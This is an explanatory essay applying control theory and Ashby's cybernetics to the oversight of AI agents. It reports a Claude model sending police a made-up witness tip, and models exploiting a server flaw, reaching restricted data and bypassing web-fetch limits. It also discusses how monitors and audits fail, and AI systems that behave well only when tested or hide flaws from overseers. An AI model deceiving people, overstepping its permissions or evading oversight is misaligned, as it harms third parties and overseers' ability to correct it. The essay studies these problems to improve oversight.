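Correcting a fault takes time in four ways. Someone has to detect that something has happened, understand what it was, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect:

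total delay = detecting + understanding + deciding + taking effect

If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the harm done before it is corrected is that rate multiplied by the total delay. A long delay also limits how strongly people can correct without overshooting, just as a bather has to adjust a slow-responding shower gently to avoid making it too hot or too cold.

It matters which of the four delays is longest. Suppose a shop's AI agent sends out 50 wrong invoices a day. The owner takes 20 days to hear of a complaint, 3 days to trace the fault, a day to decide what to do and an hour to switch the agent off. By then the agent has sent about 1,200 wrong invoices. An instant off switch would have prevented about two, while a check that revealed the fault within a day would have prevented 950.

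Wiener's examples also differ in whether detecting the error or correcting it takes longer. The sorcerer's apprentice knows at once that the broom must stop, but he doesn't know the charm to stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look it up in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The owner of the bottle factory could presumably halt production in a day, but he learns six months late that he should have. With the sycophantic GPT-4o, detection also took longer, at about three days compared with one to restore the old model.

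### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given the model the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one of the pages was on the police department's website for unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote in the tip form, "I may have information regarding this case". It added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the named street at the time, and asked the police to get in touch.

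Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

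Detection took 72 of the 81 days that passed before the police knew. The other nine days went to understanding the incident and deciding whom to tell, but the published dates don't show how long each took. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of their complaint concerns detection, since the tip would still have been ten weeks old even if Anthropic had called them within an hour of detecting the incident on 28 September.

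Speed had little to do with this case, since a person could have typed the same tip in a couple of minutes. Anthropic could have stopped the model on any day in July but didn't know there was anything to stop, so the case fits Wiener's example of ataxia better than his example of the car. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and not forwarded to detectives. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam, so it is hard to know whether a more plausible tip would have got through.

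The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and the White House, and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

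Anthropic made one quick change and began a slower one. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This works whatever caused the behaviour, so it needs no diagnosis first. The company also said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. That could help where Claude needs the web, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false tip fits that description poorly, because the instructions did not rule out using forms and so the model had no restriction to work around. Training against persistence might therefore not address the cause of the tip.

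### Fitting a slow overseer to a fast system

People can't react much faster than they do now, so organisations have to arrange the system around human reaction times. They commonly do this in five ways.

| Method | What it does about delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Makes the action wait for a person | Waiting time, and reviewers' attention |
| Automatic limits | Let a program react in the person's place | Good work stopped by mistake, and dangers that nobody described |
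| Reversible actions | Extend the time in which a correction still works | Backups and holding periods |
| Staged release | Reduces the number of people affected before a correction | Later benefits for everyone else |
| Slowing the system | Reduces what it can do during the delay | Lost output |

**Approval.** A person who must approve an action can't be too late to stop it, but the work now has to wait for the person. Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour, and that both the arrival of requests and the time each one takes vary at random. A standard formula for queues gives the average time until a request gets its answer:

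hours until an answer = 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

If a reviewer spends a minute on each request and receives 30 requests an hour, the agent waits 2 minutes on average. With 54 requests an hour it waits 10 minutes, and with 59 it waits an hour. A reviewer who is busy nearly all the time therefore responds slowly. To keep waits short, the organisation has to pay for reviewers who are often idle, or ask them about fewer actions.

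Anthropic took the second course when it let Claude operate a web browser in 2025. Claude asked the user before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen, but still expected it to fail because he didn't think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to judge the security risks. The user sees the prompt in time but may not understand it. The false tip would have been much easier to judge, because anyone still reading the prompts by then could have seen what was wrong with an invented witness statement before it went to the police.

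**Automatic limits.** A program can check every action as fast as the AI system acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that monitors for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can take a day to work out what happened without any further harm from that task.

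Ending the task because of a false alarm wastes work, and the problem grows as tasks get longer. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, independently each time. It will then stop about 5 percent of tasks that take 500 actions, but 39 percent of tasks that take 5,000. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for short tasks can make long ones impractical, and developers will be tempted to loosen the limit.

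**Reversible actions.** An email system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a company can keep database backups for 30 days. These periods help only if they are longer than the total delay, so neither would have covered a fault that took 72 days to detect. Other people may also have acted on the result before it is corrected. The police can delete a false tip, but the week a detective spent investigating it is still lost.

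Staged release gives a new system to a few users first, so a fault that appears quickly will harm only those few. The stages have to be long compared with the time a fault takes to appear. Suppose a harm appears after three weeks of use, and the number of users starts at 100 and doubles every week. When the first cases appear, 800 people are using the system. If the number had doubled every three weeks, it would be 200. Utah's acne pilot relaxes its review after a set number of patients rather than a set time, so if enrolment is fast, a stage could end before slow side effects appear.

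**Slowing the system.** An agent that takes 600 actions an hour will take 100 more in the ten minutes an overseer needs to notice a fault and stop it. At a tenth of the speed it will take only 10, but an hour's work will last ten hours. Slowing an agent also gives people only time. In Philadelphia, the model sent the police one tip and then, as far as anyone has reported, took no further action involving them for 72 days, so more time would not have helped unless someone had used it to check what the model had done.

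Organisations can combine these methods, which suit different kinds of harm. When an action is rare and irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, waiting a few minutes for approval is a minor delay. Thousands of small edits to a document are better handled by keeping a backup and reviewing the changes later.

### Dangers that nobody put on the list

All five methods depend to some degree on foresight, so they share the weakness Wiener saw in fail-safe devices, which do little against a danger nobody has recognised. The Philadelphia instructions covered dangers that someone at Anthropic had thought of, such as logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and destroying things. They did not cover lying to the police on a public form. Adding that now would prevent another false tip, but the next unforeseen danger will probably be different.

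The classifier has a similar weakness. It is meant to detect models that try to escape a test environment or get online unexpectedly. The model in Philadelphia was supposed to be online, and it filled in an ordinary form, so nothing obvious would have triggered a classifier of this kind.

Wiener's warning applies less to limits on what a system can reach. Cutting off live web access prevents false tips, unwanted purchases and every other harm that requires a live website, including those nobody has imagined. But evaluations then no longer show how a model behaves on real websites, where people will eventually use it. The barrier can also have unnoticed faults. When Anthropic ran automatic monitors over the records of recent evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off test environment, to reach outside resources it was not supposed to use. It did find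 that staff had set up some sandboxes incorrectly and that models had used these errors, though without compromising any outside system.

### Mid-course correction for successive AI systems

Wiener saw that mismatched time scales cause trouble whichever partner is slower. His example of a slow process was science, in which 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of what he contributes to. He did not accept that people should always use new powers as fast as they can. AI research now also raises his original worry, because AI systems do a growing share of the work and each one can help build the next.

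In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considered recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves or design their own successors. *Alignment* means keeping their values and behaviour in line with what people want. Much of the older theory assumed that developers would have to give the first such system exactly the right values, because any mistake would persist or grow through later versions. Millidge agreed that trying to get the values exactly right at the start is hopeless, but thought it was the wrong plan.

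Millidge asked readers to imagine a world where engineers try to reach Mars only by launching a rocket at the right angle. Turbulence and small variations in thrust always push the rocket slightly off course. Over 200 million kilometres in a straight line, an error of a thousandth of a degree becomes a miss of about 3,500 kilometres, roughly the radius of Mars. Scientists in this world might prove that nobody can reach another planet, and they would be right as long as nobody steers after launch. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure and correct their course on the way. Millidge proposed doing the same with AI systems, by testing each version for misalignment and correcting it before the next round.

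According to Millidge, this would require developers to have a target and some measure of how far a system has moved from it. Their tests would have to cover many independent ways of going wrong and run quickly compared with the pace of change. They would also need corrections, such as further training, that reliably push a system in the intended direction. He compared these to a dial marked "go left", which can be imprecise as long as turning it does not send the vehicle right. Finally, the starting point has to be reasonably good, because steering cannot save a rocket launched straight at the ground. He thought some existing models, such as Claude, might be good enough to start from.

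A toy model shows what it means to correct faster than a system drifts. Suppose that one number, e, could express how far a system's values are from what people want. Each new generation enlarges the deviation it inherits by half and adds one unit of its own, and developers remove a fraction c of the deviation before each new generation:

next e = 1.5 × (1 − c) × e + 1

| Share of the deviation removed | Deviation after 10 generations | In the long run |
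|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | Grows without limit |
| 30% | 12.6 | Grows without limit |
| 50% | 3.8 | Settles at 4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | Settles at 1.4 |

The developers need to remove more than a third of the deviation each time to keep it from eventually growing, but they never need to remove all of it. Removing only 30 percent isn't enough, even though it looks like a great success for the first ten generations.

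If test results come in one generation late, and developers correct each system using measurements of the previous one, the share has to be between one third and two thirds. Millidge proposes avoiding this delay by pausing the system after every round until the tests are finished. Even a three-month pause adds no delay when counted in generations. Engineers can't do this with a rocket, which keeps moving while they think.

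One reader of the post objected that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot a course to correct toward, and that control theory is at best a framework here. This seems partly right. A feedback loop can work without a detailed model of what it controls, but its corrections must push in the right direction, and its designers need some idea of how fast the system drifts. The 1.5 in the toy model is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.

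Another reader pointed out that the target is vague and that no reliable test measures the distance from it. This is a serious problem. If the tests in the toy model always read 4 units too low, removing half of the measured deviation leaves the true deviation at 16 instead of 4. The reader added that with a reliable test, developers could train the model until it reached the target and would not need control theory. That goes too far, because the training would itself be a feedback loop, and developers would have to repeat it whenever the system changed.

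A third reader thought that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, they claim that the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to resist, not that a small error grows with each generation. A later system with the same goals might avoid correction because doing so serves those goals better. The rocket comparison fits this possibility poorly, because a rocket behaves the same whether or not engineers are measuring its course. If a system behaved well only during tests, developers would measure almost no deviation and correct almost nothing, as in the top row of the table. The reader did not share the pessimists' view. Millidge's plan is to start with a system that accepts correction, so the disagreement is mainly about whether developers could tell that they had one.

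### How long to wait before the next model

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is positive feedback, because better models speed up the work that produces better models.

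AI systems now change more during a fixed delay than they used to. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If its models improve twice as fast, a six-month gap between reports covers about as much progress as a year did before. The company has started to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often, which should help. But METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves people outside the company with weaker evidence when they also have less time to act on it.

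Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposed wait resembles the pause Millidge wanted between rounds, but it has a fixed length, while Millidge's would last as long as the tests needed.

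A wait of 60 to 90 days may not be long enough. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip, so at that speed a 60-day wait would have ended too early and a 90-day wait would have left 18 days to respond. The comparison is rough, because people testing a new model during a compulsory wait will presumably look harder than people reviewing old evaluations. Some faults may also appear only after wide use, and no period of laboratory testing would be long enough to find those. The power to block training matters too, because finding a serious fault on day 50 achieves little if the next model goes ahead on day 61 anyway.

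A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow progress somewhat. If a company built a much stronger model every six months and could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would become a third to a half longer. The actual delay would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research. If the cycle shortened to three months, the same wait would be a much larger share of it, so a rule that sets a fixed number of days becomes stricter as development gets faster.

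David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. There is some reason for suspicion, since Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover, and a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. The wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Someone would still have to decide when a model counts as "much stronger", and Sacks's criticism is a good reason not to let the companies decide.

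## How much an overseer must know and be able to do

An overseer with plenty of time may still be unable to tell two faults apart, or may have no suitable response to one of them. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby worked out how far a controller's range of responses limits the control it can achieve, and called the result the *law of requisite variety*. *Variety* here means the number of possibilities that someone can tell apart.

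### Counting failures and responses

Ashby introduced the law as a game between two players. One represents the disturbance and picks a row of a table. The other represents the controller, sees which row was picked, and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
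| 3 | c | b | a |

A controller who wants outcome *a* can always get it here by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, the controller could not get *a* after disturbance 3.

The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the controller always responded in the same way, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. A controller with five responses can then produce any one outcome after five disturbances at most, once for each column. This gives

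number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose an AI agent can fail in 60 distinct ways and its overseer has 5 interventions. At least 60/5 = 12 different outcomes will remain, even if the overseer always knows which failure has occurred and always makes the best choice.

Ashby summed up the law in the phrase "variety can destroy variety". He pointed out that no invention can overturn it, because it is about the arrangement of a table and doesn't depend on the properties of machines. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the law that a real overseer faces a table of this kind.

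A second version allows for failures that are more common than others. It uses *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, in which a fair coin toss has one bit. Write D, R and Z for the disturbance, the response and the outcome. The assumption about columns becomes the condition that, once the response is fixed, Z is at least as uncertain as D. Then

H(D) + H(R given D) = H(R) + H(D given R) ≤ H(R) + H(Z given R) ≤ H(R) + H(Z)

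Rearranging the two ends gives the law:

H(Z) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R)

The middle term is zero for a controller that always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. If the 60 failures are equally likely, they have 5.9 bits of entropy, while the five interventions have at most 2.3 bits. That leaves at least 3.6 bits, which is the uncertainty of 12 equally likely outcomes. If one failure accounts for 90 percent of cases and the other 59 share the rest equally, the minimum falls to about 0.4 bits.

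Neither version measures how bad an outcome is. One of those 59 rare failures might wipe a customer database and still add almost nothing to the entropy. In the simple count, it is one outcome, the same as a spelling mistake. Suppose 3 of the 60 failures are disastrous and 57 are trivial. One overseer might use the five interventions to prevent the three disasters, while another corrects five spelling mistakes and lets the disasters happen. Both could end up with the same number of outcomes.

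Ashby wrote that a good thermostat has to keep the temperature within close limits and that those limits have to be the desired ones. The law deals only with the first requirement, since a controller that produced the same disaster every time would also have reduced the variety of outcomes to one.

### Making the task small enough

The assumption about columns often fails, which helps overseers. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits the first and third guests and gin suits the second, so the butler needs only two responses to three disturbances.

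Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in each column, the minimum becomes

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / (k × number of responses)

The table shows how the agent's overseer could benefit from this and from other changes.

| Change | Calculation | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 5 | 12 |
| Add five interventions | 60 / 10 | 6 |
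| Remove the access that makes 40 failures possible | 20 / 5 | 4 |
| Find out that only 15 of the failures can really occur | 15 / 5 | 3 |
| Let each intervention end 12 failures in the same way | 60 / (12 × 5) | 1 |

Grouping failures helps if all the failures in a group need the same response. An off switch is the extreme case, because it ends almost any failure in the same way, but it also ends the useful work.

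If an AI agent has no access to the web, its overseer doesn't need a separate defence against each harmful thing it could do there, though the agent can't do any useful work there either. Removing access works like a tortoise's shell, which Ashby contrasted with a fencer's skill. The shell reduces many kinds of blow to much the same small shock, whereas the fencer has to notice and parry each attack.

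Ashby's main hope for controlling very large systems was to find that some failures cannot occur. For example, six tools and ten kinds of error make 60 combinations in principle, but some errors may be possible with only one or two tools. He also mentioned lowering the standard for what is acceptable, but thought this solution somewhat trivial.

A few responses can be enough even in a complicated world. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

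The law also assumes that the controller can see which disturbance has occurred. Wang and colleagues separate the variety an agent can distinguish from the variety it can produce, and note that the agent is limited by the smaller of the two. The same applies to an overseer. If a dashboard sorts the 60 failures into only 4 categories, an overseer with 20 interventions can use at most 4 of them, and at least 15 outcomes remain.

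Ashby set an exercise about a general who has too little information and too little capacity to give orders. The general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing each one's manoeuvres can take a million bits a day. Ten signallers can send the general 576,000 bits a day, about 6 percent of the ten million needed. Even with perfect information, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

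### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, addressed what a controller must know. They announced a proof that controlling a system well requires making a model of it.

The theorem is about controllers that make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy. Suppose that in a certain state of the system a controller sometimes opens a valve and sometimes closes it, with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. If this changed the overall frequencies of two outcomes from 70 and 30 percent to 80 and 20, the entropy would fall from 0.88 to 0.72 bits. So an optimal controller never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. If it mixes actions with the same outcome, it can settle on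 one of them and lose nothing. The controller then has exactly one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a controller a model of the system.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" overstates the result Conant and Ashby prove. They concede that other controllers may do equally well without being models, though they call those controllers unnecessarily complex. Their definition of a model is also very weak. An overseer who presses the off switch whatever the AI system is doing gets the same outcome every time and has exactly one response to each state, so by their definition this overseer is a model of the AI system.

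Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a controller that merely copied the system's state would also count as a model, and that the proof assumes the controller knows this state perfectly, which real controllers rarely do. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of an internal model also fits systems that don't use one.

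Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a controller must store a model. The controller receives information at two times, must store as little as possible in between, and must then make the best decision it can. The later information also determines which of many decisions it faces.

Suppose an overseer reads an agent's logs on Monday and must decide something about the agent on Tuesday. If the only decision she could face is whether to block the agent, and she would block it if the risk of a data leak is above 5 percent, she needs to remember only whether the risk is above 5 percent. If she may have to decide about any of a hundred actions, each with its own acceptable risk, she has to remember the risk itself. Wentworth proved that if the possible decisions vary enough, the minimum a controller must store is equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's states. *A Generalization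 of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also drops the requirement that the system's state and the response completely determine the outcome.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the claim that every good controller has a model, but changed the meaning of "model". They count a controller as good if, from some set of starting points, it keeps things within acceptable limits forever, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25°. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently as new readings come in. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This explains how simple robots can do their tasks with no apparent model inside.

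In an article for the May 2026 issue of *Philosophical Transactions A*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues propose the theorem as a guide to building *world models*, the internal representations that let an AI system predict its surroundings. According to *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), a notice from their institute, JOPRO, they also describe using an additional model to watch the system and supervise the loop between the system and the controller, much as a person might oversee an automatic monitor. They acknowledge that some physical systems challenge the idea of a close match between controller and system when conditions are uneven or unlike earlier experience. Overseers most need help in those conditions.

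None of this work proves that every overseer needs a detailed model of the AI system. Wentworth's version most resembles human oversight, because overseers usually gather information before they know what they will have to decide.

### Does an overseer need to know how the AI works?

People can use feedback to control a machine they only partly understand, as with Wiener's motor. Amo Alonso and Pavone make the same point about jet engines and chemical reactors. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from Ashby's work on "black boxes" that a long enough record of a machine's inputs and outputs can replace knowledge of its workings, provided the tests reveal the differences that matter.

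That condition is hard to meet if a system behaves differently only in rare circumstances. Suppose two models respond alike to nearly every prompt, but one reveals passwords whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which happens once in a million prompts. A thousand ordinary test prompts have only a 0.1 percent chance of including the phrase. Someone who found signs of the phrase in the model's internal calculations could test it with a single prompt.

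Internal readings can also give earlier warning. In an example from Conant and Ashby, a cow in a stream of icy air starts to warm itself before its blood has cooled, because it feels the cold on its skin. If a monitor could recognise from a model's activations that the model was preparing a harmful action, an overseer could likewise respond before the model acted.

An overseer needs a model of the AI system's relevant behaviour, including the conditions under which that behaviour changes. Understanding how the system works internally is one way to get such a model, and it is most useful when ordinary tests are unlikely to produce those conditions.

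In other cases the overseer doesn't know how several harmless-looking actions are connected. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines a company in which one agent may read confidential documents about a deal and another may send messages to a trading desk. Each action is allowed, and the company breaks the rules only if information from the documents reaches the traders. A log that lists every action, its time and whether it had permission can't show whether this happened, even if nobody has tampered with it. The record would also have to identify the confidential information and trace where it went. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three groups of experts would judge the same cases from records with different amounts of detail, but has not reported results.

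### Can a one-off audit match an agent that chooses its own path?

Telukunta and colleagues apply requisite variety to companies that run many agents. Their CASE framework uses a different field at each scale: control theory for a single agent, the study of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, cybernetics for teams of people and agents, and the engineering of reliable online services for the whole fleet.

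They endorse Janssen's claim that a single audit cannot be enough to oversee agents that choose their own paths. Janssen's reason is that an audit happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible paths, so an auditor who examines 1,000 of them has seen almost none.

An audit can still cover all of these paths if it checks a limit that applies to every step. If the company's payment system refuses any payment above $100, no path can include a larger one, and the auditor needs to test only the payment system. A single audit is much less useful for finding faults in how the agent uses its access, such as paying $90 to the wrong supplier. It also cannot detect whether someone removes the limit a week later. Janssen presents the claim as an application of Ashby's law, not as a proof, and notes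 that the good regulator theorem does not cover someone who only evaluates a system afterwards.

Telukunta and colleagues go further, writing that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They argue that the number of things agents can do multiplies with every agent and tool, while a person's capacity stays the same. Ashby's law doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the law concerns disturbances, and most differences in behaviour aren't disturbances. For example, an agent can word a polite email in a million ways without the overseer needing a different response to each.

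Their first formula does not support it either:

H(oversight) ≥ H(agents) − H(agents given oversight)

The right-hand side measures how much one can learn about what the agents did from the overseer's responses. This can never exceed the variety of those responses, so every possible overseer satisfies the condition, including one who approves everything, for whom both sides are zero.

A second condition is more useful because an organisation can fail it. The variety that staff can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must be at least as large as the agents' variety at the busiest time. If agents can create 600 situations that need different responses and the staff can handle 20, the tools must multiply the staff's capacity by at least 30. Telukunta and colleagues admit that these quantities are hard to estimate precisely in a working company.

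They also point out that making agents easier to launch adds to the work of overseeing them. Ten agents form 45 pairs whose members might interfere with each other, and 100 agents form 4,950. A company that automates the release of new agents but not their oversight can therefore quickly have more to oversee than it can manage.

Their remedy is a division of labour, an idea they credit partly to the trade press. Machines absorb the variety, while people set the limits and answer for the consequences. Routine cases never reach a person. An AI system investigates unusual cases and passes the hardest to people, with a summary of what the agent intended, how far it strayed and what might fix the problem. A severe alarm goes straight to a responsible executive.

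This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but people need knowledge to set good limits. If they see only the exceptions, they may learn too little about ordinary work to notice when a limit has become too loose. They also depend on the machines to recognise exceptions.

The evidence for CASE does not test this division of labour. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that 82 percent involved more than one of the framework's four layers. They also used public documents to score how 35 companies use agents, and all 35 fell into the lowest of five maturity levels. Since they counted any undocumented safeguard as absent, the low scores may partly reflect what companies choose to publish. To show that the division of labour works, someone would have to compare failure rates with and without it.

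### AI assistance as added capacity

Ashby thought that people could build regulators with more capacity than their own. Someone who has to adjust a water bath's temperature up or down 100 times a day makes 36,500 two-way choices in a year. If designing a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, the thermostat replaces about 36 times that many in its first year. 20 people may be unable to control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but able to keep 2,000 air conditioners in working order.

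This doesn't break the law of requisite variety, because the extra capacity comes from elsewhere. The air conditioners' designers supplied part of it, and the machines measure each room's temperature without the mechanics' help. Ashby compared this with a crane, whose driver moves a lever but does none of the lifting.

An AI monitor can add capacity in the same way. It reads logs that no person has time to read, and it has learned distinctions in training that its users never had to spell out. It might sort the agent's 60 failures into five groups, one for each of the overseer's interventions, so that the overseer only has to recognise five situations. But if the monitor puts deleting a temporary file in the same group as deleting the only backup, the overseer will respond to both in the same way.

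A mechanic can use a thermometer to check whether an air conditioner works. People who use an AI monitor may have no similar way to check it, especially if they chose it because it can judge things they cannot.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. Language models played against each other in a debate, the deduction game Mafia, a search for a flaw that one model had hidden in a program, and a war game. The researchers compared the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points weaker than an opponent would expect to score about 9 percent. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed about half the time in the debate and about 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model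 supervises a somewhat stronger one. Success rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

The games are simplified, and a real overseer might have advantages the weaker players lacked, such as the power to restrict the stronger system beforehand. Still, a weaker assistant evidently adds much more capacity on some tasks than on others, so its success in one kind of oversight is a poor reason to rely on it in another.

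### Who checks the checker?

If people use an assistant because they cannot check the work themselves, they need some other reason to trust the assistant. A second assistant could check it, but then someone has to check the second assistant. Ashby saw no difficulty in adding levels, and remarked that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could also claim to regulate the 2,000 rooms. But adding a level helps only if it catches faults in the level below.

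One answer is to use checkers that make different mistakes, since a second AI judge does little about errors it shares with the first. Telukunta and colleagues give a small example from their classification of incidents. They had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 363 candidates twice, with differently worded instructions, and the two runs disagreed on 16. They then gave the original instructions to another company's model, GPT-5.6, and found 32 disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.83 for the first comparison and 0.64 for the second. Settling the new disagreements added 13 incidents that the first check had left out, though the researchers later removed one. Checking Claude against itself had therefore missed 12 of the final 62 incidents.

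Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, an assistant might search a large program for security flaws and report an input that makes the program reveal a password. A person can confirm the flaw by trying that input, without trusting the assistant or knowing how it found the flaw.

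This works for the flaws an assistant reports. If it reports nothing, the program may be safe, or the assistant may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about it. To confirm there is no flaw, a person might have to repeat the whole search. An organisation could test the assistant by planting known flaws, as it might with human reviewers, but a dishonest assistant could report those and hide a real one.

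For some claims, a machine-checked proof can close this gap. For example, the assistant writes a proof that no input can make the program reveal a password, and a proof checker tests whether each step follows from fixed logical rules. The checker doesn't need to be as capable as the system that wrote the proof. It can be a fairly small program that people have examined closely, so the chain of checkers can end there.

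People still have to check that the proof covers the right property. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort a list of customers and proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The proof checker would accept the proof, and a person would have to notice that nobody had required the output to contain the same customers as the input.
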